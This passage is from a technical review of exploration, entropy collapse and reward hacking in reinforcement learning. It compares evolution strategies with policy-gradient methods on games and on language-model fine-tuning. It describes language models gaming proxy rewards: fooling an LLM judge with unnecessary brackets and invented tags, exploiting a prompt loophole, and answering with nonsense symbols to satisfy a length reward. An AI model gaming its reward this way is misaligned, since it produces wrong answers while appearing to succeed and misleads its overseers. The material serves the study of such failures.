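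A policy should become more certain as it finds good actions, so low entropy alone does not prove a stall. *Long-MDR* therefore diagnoses collapse only if entropy keeps falling after the reward stops rising.

An evolution strategy with a fixed $\sigma$ adds the same amount of noise to the network's weights throughout training, so it has no direct equivalent of this feedback loop. But once the network strongly favours one action, the same noise may change fewer of its actions, which would also reduce exploration.

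### Adding novelty to deep networks

Such and colleagues also ran their genetic algorithm on the image-based maze with novelty in place of reward, and it found the goal. The genetic algorithm, ES, DQN and A2C (a close relative of A3C) all failed when they optimised for reward. DQN ended in the dead end near the goal. A2C often visited that dead end early in training but settled in another part of the maze, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They gave DQN and A2C a reward for progress at every step, which provides more information than a single score at the end but doesn't remove the dead end. Neither had an added exploration method. The experiment therefore shows the value of seeking novelty, but a gradient-based method with similar help might also have succeeded.

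Conti and colleagues added novelty to ES in three ways. NS-ES moves the weights towards perturbed copies with novel behaviour, without using the reward. NSR-ES ranks the copies by reward and by novelty, and averages the two rankings. NSRA-ES starts with reward alone, relies more on novelty when progress stops, and relies more on reward again when the score improves.

They tested all three on the simulated humanoid, using its final position to measure novelty. In one task, the humanoid earned reward for walking in any direction. In the other, it earned reward for how far forwards it walked, but a three-sided enclosure stood in its path. The table gives the median of ten runs, and its two rows use different scoring scales.

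| Task | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Enclosure in the path | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

Plain ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs, although each run tested 8 million perturbed copies. NSRA-ES also walked in at first, then put more weight on novelty until it found a way round. On open ground, NSRA-ES scored about as well as plain ES, but NS-ES and NSR-ES scored lower.

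The novelty-seeking versions trained five policies at once while plain ES trained only one, so Conti and colleagues had not yet separated the effect of novelty from that of having several policies. Since ten independent runs of plain ES all got stuck, five policies that weren't rewarded for novelty would probably have got stuck too. No policy gradient method was run on this task, so it is unclear whether noise in the actions would have helped the humanoid escape.

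Conti and colleagues then trained the four versions on 12 Atari games, including five where they had already seen plain ES stall. They took scores for gradient-based methods from earlier work. Noisy DQN adds learned noise to its weights, and A3C+ rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The table shows the five games where plain ES had stalled and three others.

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES | DQN | Noisy DQN | A3C+ |
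|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite (stall) | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 1,000 | 753 | 507 |
| Seaquest (stall) | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 4,163 | 2,282 | 2,274 |
| Q\*bert (stall) | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 11,241 | 15,545 | 15,805 |
| Beam Rider (stall) | 872 | 806 | 877 | 906 | 10,564 | 20,793 | 5,992 |
| Freeway (stall) | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 31 | 32 | 27.3 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 | 2,404 | 2,403 | 1,848 |
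| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 | 4,806 | 6,920 | 7,956 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 142.5 |

NSR-ES beat plain ES in all five games with a known stall, though the gain ranged from less than 1 percent in Beam Rider to eightfold in Frostbite. In the other seven games, it scored lower than plain ES in six and tied at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Exploration therefore helps when an optimiser stalls but wastes effort where following the reward already works.

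NSRA-ES did not escape the stall in Seaquest because it reduced the weight on reward by only 0.05 after every 50 generations without progress, so in 200 generations the weight could fall only to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues allowed a change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did as well as NSR-ES.

Novelty in the Atari games was measured by comparing the contents of the game's memory at every step and adding up the differences, which favours long games. A submarine that surfaces for air lives longer, so part of the success in Seaquest may come from an accidental bonus for survival. The gradient-based agents trained on about a tenth as many frames, yet far outscored every version of ES in Q\*bert and Beam Rider.

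### Games where random search does well

Random search offers another way to detect a stall, because it draws each policy independently and so cannot get stuck in a local optimum. If it beats a trained agent, the better policy was easy to find, and something about the training kept the agent from finding it.

Such and colleagues compared random search with published results on 13 Atari games. Random search outscored DQN in three games, ES in three and A3C in six. In Frostbite, it scored 1,164, against 797 for DQN, 370 for ES and 191 for A3C. In Skiing, it also beat all three, scoring −7,679 against their scores of −10,911 to −15,443.

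In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving rows of ice, then enters it for a large reward. The best random policy completed a sequence of 17 actions, built the igloo, went in and repeated the process on the next level, rather than simply repeating one button. It scored 3,620, and its median over 200 further games with varied starts was 3,170, so the high score was not just a single lucky result.

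These comparisons have weaknesses. DQN trained on a fifth as many frames, and the A3C scores came from games that began in positions from human play. Random search also lost to the genetic algorithm in all 13 games. A wide search can find a promising policy, but improving it takes further steps from there.

### Remedies for gradient-based methods

The most direct remedy for entropy collapse is an *entropy bonus*, which adds $\beta H(\pi)$ to the objective so that the policy earns something for staying uncertain. In a choice that affects only the immediate reward $r(a)$, the best policy under this objective is

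$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns 0. With an entropy bonus weighted by $\beta = 0.1$, the policy takes the worse action about once in 22,000 tries. A language model might have to choose between one useful token and 49,999 useless ones. With the same $\beta$, each useless token is still about 22,000 times less likely than the useful one, but together they take 69 percent of the probability. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 cuts their share to about 0.01 percent. The useful range of $\beta$ is therefore narrow, and a bonus that works in a game with a few buttons can make a language model pick useless tokens most of the time.

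*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that plain GRPO suffered entropy collapse, while GRPO with an entropy bonus suffered an *entropy explosion*, in which the policy became too random to train stably. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that another remedy, giving more credit to uncertain tokens, often fails to prevent collapse because it strengthens the updates on those tokens.

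Clip-Higher raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, which gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that this prevents collapse but that performance still stalls later. *Long-MDR* intervenes only after detecting a collapse. It returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

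An entropy bonus encourages variety in each action, while an *exploration bonus* directs the agent towards unfamiliar states by rewarding it for reaching them, as in A3C+. Exploration bonuses are most useful when the game gives almost no reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, A3C+ scored 142.5, while DQN and every version of ES scored almost nothing. However, A3C+ did worse than plain DQN in seven of the 12 games. For language models, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for final answers that the model has rarely given, which encourage it to try other solutions instead of rewording the same one.

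An agent that explores at random from the start of each game may never get back to a distant room it once reached. Go-Explore first returns to such places, then explores from there. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best, and a mean of over 650,000 with help from human knowledge of the game. With such help, it was the first algorithm to score above zero in Pitfall. This first version made the simulator deterministic while searching, then used imitation learning to train a policy that could repeat the solution reliably. It is therefore best suited to tasks with a simulator that researchers can control.

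Recent work on black-box methods tries to combine the strengths of both families. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that evolving networks helps where gradient-based methods explore poorly, but that evolution alone refines a policy inefficiently. It therefore explores with evolution and refines with policy gradients. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that evolution strategies use samples less efficiently than gradient-based methods.

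Larger populations are now practical too. Sarkar and colleagues found that their faster form of ES performs as well as the ordinary one when training agents from scratch. A million copies would reveal rare improvements that a thousand would miss, but ES would still be improving the average across copies. In the corridor example, that average is 48 whether ES estimates it from a thousand copies or a million.

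Average final scores don't show whether ES or PPO stalls more. A method that scores 500 in every run has the same average as one that scores 1,000 in half its runs and zero in the rest, but only the second has an obvious problem with stalls. Comparing the two methods therefore requires the results of individual runs.

### Does escaping stalls lead to exploits?

A search that explores more widely should stall less often, but it may also find more loopholes. Suppose each new strategy has a 5 percent chance of being the intended solution and a 0.5 percent chance of being an exploit that scores higher. The search keeps the highest-scoring strategy it has found.

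| Strategies tried | Still stalled | Intended solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 60% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 0.7% | 99.3% |

In this invented example, more exploration helps at first and then does harm. This result depends on a reachable exploit that scores higher than the intended solution. Without one, wider exploration would only reduce stalls.

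Go-Explore is the clearest real example of the trade-off. It solved Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest exploration problems in Atari, and in doing so scored high enough to trigger a fault that makes the game's score roll over. Weaker agents had stalled long before that point, and *First return, then explore* states that no earlier method had come anywhere near the score needed to trigger the fault.

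Other escapes led to the intended behaviour. The humanoid walked round the enclosure, the robot reached the end of the maze, and the random Frostbite policy built its igloo. In Q\*bert, where canonical ES once found a bug worth almost a million points, adding novelty raised the median score only from 1,075 to 1,400. These medians show no sign of the bug, but a median of five runs would hide a single run that found it. Conti and colleagues compared scores without counting exploits, so their results can't show whether novelty made exploits more common.

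An exploration bonus can create a new loophole, because novelty is another proxy reward. The robots in the maze without outer walls could score as novel by wandering outside, just as the boat collected points in the lagoon.

Low entropy gives only limited protection against exploits. Suppose a scoring bug gives full marks to any answer containing a certain token. If the token's probability at each position falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 before the model first samples it, the share of 100-token answers that contain it falls from about 10 percent to 0.1 percent. But if the model samples the token before entropy falls, the same loss of entropy makes it repeat the exploit and stop producing honest answers.

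Some ways of preserving variety may even reduce exploits. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* cites an argument that penalising KL divergence from a reference model both keeps entropy up and makes the policy less likely to overfit to misleading rewards. Such a penalty preserves alternatives the reference model already produced, whereas novelty search and Go-Explore look for behaviour no earlier policy has shown. The trade-off is therefore more likely to apply to methods that seek new behaviour than to those that only stop a policy from becoming too certain.

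## Whether averaging over perturbed weights avoids fragile exploits

In the image-based maze, ES stopped short of a narrow corridor because most of its perturbed copies would have hit the walls. The same averaging might keep ES away from an exploit that works only when the weights have almost exactly the right values. Most copies near those weights would miss the exploit, so the average return, which ES maximises, would be low there.

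Qiu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why ES did not hack the reward when they trained a language model to give short answers, while GRPO sometimes did. They argue that a hacked solution usually has no good solutions near it. They also suggest that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, but write that this idea still needs direct evidence.

### How averaging lowers a narrow peak

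Suppose that the return around some best weights $\theta^*$ has the shape of a bell curve with height $H$ and width $w$, and that it depends on $k$ independent directions in weight space:

$$R(\theta) = H\,e^{-\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2/(2w^2)}.$$

Here the distance $\|\theta-\theta^*\|$ counts only movement in those $k$ directions. ES adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If the central policy sits exactly on the peak, noise in one direction multiplies the average return by

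$$\int e^{-x^2/(2w^2)}\,\frac{e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

The directions are independent, so their factors multiply, and the height of the smoothed peak is

$$R_\sigma(\theta^*) = H\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{k/2}.$$

Now compare a tall, narrow exploit ($H=10$, $w=0.5$) with a low, broad intended solution ($H=1$, $w=3$), using $\sigma = 1$.

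| Sensitive directions $k$ | Exploit, smoothed | Intended solution, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.59 |

The exploit still has the higher average with up to three sensitive directions, but the intended solution has the higher average with four or more. Raising the exploit's value from 10 to 1,000 would only move this threshold from four directions to ten.

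A network can have billions of weights and still have a small $k$, because $k$ counts only the directions along which the return changes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models' low intrinsic dimensionality, which means that adjusting a few directions can achieve most of what training needs, may explain why 30 perturbed copies are enough to train them. If an exploit depends on similarly few directions, averaging will provide little protection against it.

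### When the protection fails

Averaging protects against the exploit only if the exploit is narrower than the intended solution. If both have a width of 3, the exploit's smoothed height at $k=4$ is 8.1 and the intended solution's is 0.81, and the exploit stays ten times higher for any $\sigma$ and $k$.

It also depends on $\sigma$ being large enough relative to the exploit's width. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the original widths, the smoothed heights at $k=4$ are 9.25 and 1.00, so averaging barely affects the comparison. In a large network, a perturbation can be large overall and still move the weights very little along any one direction.

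According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the slope of the smoothed objective changes by at most $2/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, even if the reward jumps between right and wrong. A bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width $w$ has a curvature of $1/w^2$ at its top, so in the smoothed objective its width must be at least about $0.7\sigma$. With a $\sigma$ of 0.001, which Qiu and colleagues used in some runs, this limit still allows very narrow peaks.

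A peak can trap ES even after averaging has lowered it, because ES follows the local slope and doesn't compare distant peaks. Averaging also widens the peak, from $w$ to $\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$. At a distance of 3 from the exploit, the return is less than a millionth without smoothing, but 0.12 with smoothing at $\sigma=1$ and $k=1$. Noise in the weights can therefore draw ES towards an exploit that a method taking tiny steps would miss.

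### Flat solutions in optimisation theory

Optimisation theorists use the name *zeroth-order* for methods that estimate a gradient from scores alone, and Salimans and colleagues note that their ES estimator belongs to this class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, studied which solutions such methods prefer. Applied to a return that varies smoothly with the weights, their starting point is

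$$R_\sigma(\theta) \approx R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 R(\theta)\right).$$

The last term adds up the curvature in all directions, which is negative at a peak. For the bell-shaped peak, the formula gives $H\left(1 - k\sigma^2/(2w^2)\right)$, so averaging lowers a narrow peak more than a broad one. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $k = 4$, the exploit loses about 8 percent of its height.

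The paper's theorem assumes that the loss, the score that training tries to lower, is smooth and convex, so it has no separate valleys. Under these assumptions, the method approaches the weights with the least total curvature among all those that achieve the lowest loss. The theorem therefore covers only the choice between equally good solutions, not an exploit that outscores the intended behaviour. Neural networks also generally don't have convex losses.

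One of the paper's examples raises a further difficulty for the claim about exploits, because weights that give the same output can have very different curvatures. In a simplified version with two weights, $y$ and $z$, the model outputs their product, which should equal 1. Both $y=z=1$ and $y=10$, $z=0.1$ give the correct output, but the total curvature is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. In a larger version, ordinary gradient descent left the curvature almost unchanged, while the zeroth-order method reduced it. The reduction disappeared as the noise shrank towards zero.

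Averaging over perturbed weights can favour one set of weights over another even when both produce identical behaviour. Many different networks could steer the CoastRunners boat round the lagoon, and some will tolerate noise better than others. Evolution strategies (ES) would favour the more noise-tolerant networks, but the boat would still circle the lagoon instead of finishing the race.

### Four simple landscapes

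In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman and colleagues compared ES with finite differences, which test only tiny changes, on landscapes where the return depends on two numbers. In the table, $\sigma$ was between 0.12 and 0.18.

| Landscape | ES with large $\sigma$ | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fleeting Peaks: several small peaks on the way to the best area | passed them and reached the best area | stopped at the first small peak |
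| Narrowing Path: a ridge that rises but becomes ever narrower | stopped partway | followed it to the end |
| Gradient Gap: a strip of zero return across an upward slope | crossed the strip | stopped at its edge |
| Donut: a hill whose top has a hole with zero return | settled over the hole | stopped at its edge |

Averaging avoids exploits that resemble the small peaks in the Fleeting Peaks landscape, but it also prevents ES from reaching an intended solution that lies at the end of the Narrowing Path. In the Donut, most of the perturbed copies score well but the central policy earns nothing, which would matter to anyone planning to use that policy alone. With a $\sigma$ of 0.002, ES behaved much like finite differences in the Donut and Fleeting Peaks landscapes.

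The gap also shows that ES can use information from beyond a drop in return. ES stayed where it was when nothing good lay on the far side. Finite differences could cross the gap with enough momentum, which keeps a search moving in its previous direction, but momentum also carried them into the empty area when nothing lay beyond it. An exploit on the far side would attract ES just as an intended solution would.

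### Perturbing trained humanoids

Lehman and colleagues then tested whether averaging had the same effect in a real training problem. They trained the simulated humanoid with ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, but not with finite differences, until each policy scored about 6,000. All the policies used the same network of about 167,000 weights.

They took ten policies from each method and measured each policy's average return over 1,000 episodes. They then made 1,000 perturbed copies of each policy with a $\sigma$ of 0.02 and ran every copy for 100 episodes. A policy's robustness score was the median copy's return divided by the original policy's return.

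The ES policies were significantly more robust than those from TRPO or the genetic algorithm ($p<0.01$). The genetic algorithm's policies were the least robust, even under the much smaller perturbations of 0.00224 used in its training, and even though TRPO never perturbs its weights. Robustness to changed weights is therefore not a general property of black-box methods, but the robustness of ES is consistent with its objective, which averages over perturbed weights.

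The test used the same noise level as ES training, so only the ES policies had been trained under it. Salimans and colleagues had chosen that level, $\sigma = 0.02$, for performance rather than robustness. All of the policies walked competently, and Lehman and colleagues did not sort them into exploits and intended solutions. The experiment therefore shows that ES finds policies that tolerate changed weights, but not whether exploits tolerate them less well than intended solutions do.

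### From sharp peaks to inaccurate rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on a proxy reward and argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks in the proxy.

The argument starts from a peak that is flat in weight space, where small changes to the weights barely reduce the reward. Under certain assumptions, the policy at such a peak rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. A further assumption is that the true reward changes gradually, so that two answers at most $\delta$ apart differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy rates two such answers more than $K$ apart, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair.

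They measure the error with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the difference between their rewards. The corresponding loss is high when the proxy gives a low probability to people's actual preferences. If a fraction $P$ of the answer pairs are too sharp, the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

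$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

For example, suppose that the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.5, and that 10 percent of all answer pairs consist of similar answers whose proxy rewards differ by more than 3. The excess loss is then at least $2 \times (0.953-0.622)^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.022$.

By this argument, a sharp peak implies that the proxy is inaccurate, but the proxy may also be inaccurate at a flat peak. Ackermann and colleagues say their proof doesn't rule out flat but incorrect regions.

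The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It further assumes that answers close to each other, by some measure of distance, have similar true rewards. In arithmetic, "42" and "43" look almost alike, but only one may be correct, so their true rewards can differ sharply. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that mathematical reasoning may still violate this assumption.

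### Penalising steep gradients

Their method, *gradient regularisation*, subtracts a penalty for steepness from the usual objective:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J_{\text{proxy}}(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp it is, so the penalty acts on the way up. A bell-shaped peak has a maximum slope of about $0.61H/w$, which is 12 for the exploit in the earlier example and 0.2 for the intended solution. The exploit would still have a slope of 2 if it were as broad as the intended solution, so the penalty responds to height as well as sharpness.

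The researchers estimate the penalty's effect from a second gradient computed at slightly changed weights. On their hardware, this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

They tested the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In others, a language model given the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test questions that the trained models answered correctly. Results for the models with 0.5 billion weights are averages over three runs.

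| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores rose steeply while the share of correct answers fell. Ackermann and colleagues show that the 0.5-billion-weight model's gradient norm (the length of the gradient) rose as the hacking began. This would be expected if the policy were climbing a steep peak, but the timing alone does not show that the steepness caused the hacking.

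A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, also reduced the hacking. But it limited useful learning, and with the fixed rule it lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. Gradient regularisation did better in all four settings. In a test of general instructions, another language model compared the answers of a model with 3 billion weights with reference answers. It preferred the 3-billion-weight model's answers in 59.2 percent of comparisons after gradient regularisation, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither.

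A separate experiment on summarising text measured sharpness directly, as the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the weights. During training, the reference model of the KL penalty was repeatedly reset to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm rose and then fell, and the sharpness and the proxy's error fell with it. This supports the link between sharpness and error, but all three quantities change as training settles, so they could fall together for another reason.

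All these experiments used policy gradients. If flatness does protect against exploits, a gradient-based method can optimise for it too. Comparing ES with a policy gradient that lacks a penalty that favours flatness therefore can't show that only black-box methods offer this protection.

### Sharp rewards in image generators

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score highly on a reward model that imitates human preferences. To measure sharpness, they changed each generated image slightly in the direction that reduced its reward fastest and recorded the drop.

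During training, the sharpness of the reward correlated negatively with image quality as scored by two other reward models (−0.80 and −0.67). These scores are proxies for human judgement, and sharpness and image quality both change during training, which could by itself produce some of the correlation.

Kim and Sim reduced reward hacking by training on the lowest reward found near each image, near the current weights, or both. Combining the two worked best. However, unlike ES or an ordinary policy gradient, their training method backpropagates through the reward model, so it can find tiny changes to an image that raise the score without improving the picture. Such exploits are fragile almost by definition, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds, such as exploiting a bug in a game.

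### Exploits that are not fragile

An optimiser receives only returns, which don't distinguish an exploit from an intended solution. There is no general reason to expect exploits to need more precise weights than intended solutions do. The evolved program that shot from the corner in Centipede suggests that they can need less precision. A network can imitate most of that program with one large constant, so small changes to its other weights would rarely alter its actions. A policy that tracks and dodges enemies depends on many more weights.

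Averaging can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose that skilled play earns 10 but has a width of 0.5, while a crude routine earns 1 and has a width of 3. With four sensitive directions and $\sigma=1$, their smoothed returns are 0.40 and 0.81. ES therefore stalls at the crude routine, which earns far less than skilled play.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, gradient regularisation, could even cause reward hacking if a proxy has flat but incorrect peaks, where a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments.

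Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report a case in which penalising sharpness failed. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured true performance on problems without it. They compared plain reinforcement learning with gradient regularisation and with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which computes each update at nearby weights where the policy does worse. Their own method restricts updates to directions learned from brief training on clean data.

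| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (five) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Plain reinforcement learning exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. Both methods that favour flat solutions delayed the decline in true reward, but after two passes it was zero for them as well. This would make sense if a wide range of weights can exploit the loophole. However, Deng and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of the hacked policies, so the penalties may have been too weak. They describe the study as preliminary.

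### Does ES drift towards sharp peaks?

Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) claim in *ESSAM* that ES tends to drive language models towards sharp solutions, which do worse on new questions. This contradicts the argument for averaging. Their remedy combines ES with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It uses one set of perturbed copies to step towards lower reward, tests a second set around the new point, and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

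Seven language models averaged 70.14 percent accuracy before training on GSM8K. After training, the average was 75.97 percent with ES, 78.27 percent with ESSAM, 77.72 percent with PPO and 78.34 percent with GRPO.

ESSAM's higher test accuracy, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of flatter solutions, may instead reflect plain ES learning less in the same number of steps. ESSAM tests two sets of model copies per update instead of one, and it often earned higher rewards on the training questions too.

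The claim also conflicts with the analysis by Zhang, Li and colleagues, in which noise in the weights favours flatter solutions. At a very small $\sigma$ that preference almost disappears, and ES would be about as likely as an ordinary gradient method to end on a sharp peak. Sun and colleagues' own derivation treats ES as an estimate of the ordinary gradient, with an error that shrinks with $\sigma$. This could explain why ES fails to find flat solutions, but not why it would favour sharp ones.

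### Different measures of sharpness

Part of the disagreement comes from using the same word for different measurements.

| Source | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | weights, at random | return of the median copy, relative to the original |
| Ackermann and colleagues | weights, at random | largest drop among 32 copies |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | weights, in all directions | total curvature at one point |
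| Kim and Sim | image, in the worst direction | drop in reward |
| Sun and colleagues | nothing | accuracy on new questions |

Suppose that 31 of 32 perturbed copies of a policy score as well as the original and one scores zero. The policy is perfectly robust if we measure fragility by the median drop in score, but as fragile as possible if we measure it by the largest drop. ES maximises the average score, which falls by about 3 percent, so it would hardly avoid this policy.

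Repeating Lehman and colleagues' test on known exploits, rather than on walking, could settle more of the question. Researchers could train some policies to use a planted loophole and others to do the task properly, then add the same noise to both groups' weights and compare how quickly their returns fall. If the exploits' returns fell no faster, averaging over weights would offer no protection against that loophole.

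### Changed weights and changed starting conditions

A policy can tolerate changed weights without tolerating a changed situation. When episodes begin from different starting conditions $c$, ES climbs

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\epsilon}\,R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon;\,c).$$

The noise $\epsilon$ varies only the weights, so an exploit can survive it and still fail from a different start, which only variation in $c$ would test. For example, a boat might steer through the lagoon by a fixed rhythm and ignore the screen. If its preferred action always scores 5 more than the next best and the noise shifts this gap by a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one action in a million will change, so nearly every perturbed copy will repeat the exploit. But if the boat starts a few metres to one side, the same rhythm may take it into a pier.

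Lehman and colleagues speculate that policies in robust regions of weight space may also cope with other kinds of noise, but leave the question to future work. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to language models, cites some evidence for this from Lee and Yoon, who found that policies with a flatter reward are more robust to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards.

Other results suggest the connection has limits. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) added noise to the actions while training three simulated bodies with Salimans and colleagues' version of ES. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did no harm and sometimes helped. Noise that started near 1, as in PPO, made results significantly worse on all three, although PPO can learn with that much noise. Canonical ES trained its best Q\*bert policy with noise in the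 weights, but that policy scored low in 22 of 30 test games with varied starts.

Varying the starts would discourage exploits that need one exact position, since they would usually fail. It would not deter a policy like the Centipede program, which can reach its corner from wherever it starts.

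## Language models trained by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning

The humanoids that Lehman and colleagues perturbed all walked competently, so their robustness test could not show whether ES avoids exploits. Qiu and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training the same language model with ES and with GRPO on an easily exploited reward and noting which runs exploited it.

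### A reward for length alone

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights, and the aim was to make its answers shorter. For each prompt, Qiu and colleagues chose a shortest correct answer $s$ and scored the model's answer $y$ by

$$R = -\,|\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)|,$$

where len counts characters. The best possible reward is zero, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct.

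Training used only two prompts. One asks for the sum of 3 and 5. The reference answer is "8", but "7" and "#" earn the same full reward. The other asks whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reference answer is "No", although "Yes" follows from the premises. "Yes" scores −1 because it is one character too long, while any two-character answer gets the full reward of 0.

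In this exploit, nonsense of the right length earns exactly as much reward as the reference answer, so a model that already answers "8" and "No" gains nothing by switching to symbols. The boat, by contrast, earned more points by looping in the lagoon than it could have by finishing the race. Both methods started from the same model, so if one ends with words and the other with symbols, the cause must lie in how each method searches.

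The reward also gives little sign that anything is wrong. The test set had eight prompts, with reference answers such as "Paris", "84" and "Red". Answering all eight with two arbitrary symbols would miss the reference length by only 1.1 characters on average, while the correct sentence "The capital of France is Paris." misses it by 26.

### Reward and divergence over four runs

Both methods trained for 1,000 iterations and produced 30 answers per prompt in each iteration, or 60,000 answers in total. Qiu and colleagues ran every setting with four random seeds. For ES, they tried three perturbation scales $\sigma$ and set the learning rate to $\sigma/2$. ES had no penalty for moving away from the original model. For GRPO, they tried 11 weights for the KL penalty ($\beta = 0$ and ten values from 0.01 to 1).

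The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85. Rewards are rescaled so that the best answers score close to 1. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Reward hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
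| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols instead of words. ES reached similar or higher rewards without producing such answers, even though its reward did not favour words over symbols.

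A slightly stronger penalty ($\beta = 0.0167$) stopped GRPO from hacking in this task, and GRPO still earned almost as much reward as the better ES setting. Qiu and colleagues object that the right penalty probably depends on the problem and takes a long search to find. Lowering the learning rate did not work as a substitute for a stronger penalty, because at the two lowest rates they tried, GRPO's rewards stayed close to the original model's, whatever the penalty.

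### How much the comparison can support

Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" hacked the reward, but the strength of the evidence for a difference between GRPO and ES depends heavily on how many runs did so. Eight GRPO runs used the two weakest penalties, and the table includes eight ES runs. If both methods were equally prone to hacking, two hacked runs among these 16 would both be GRPO runs about 23 percent of the time, and four hacked runs would all be GRPO runs about 4 percent of the time.

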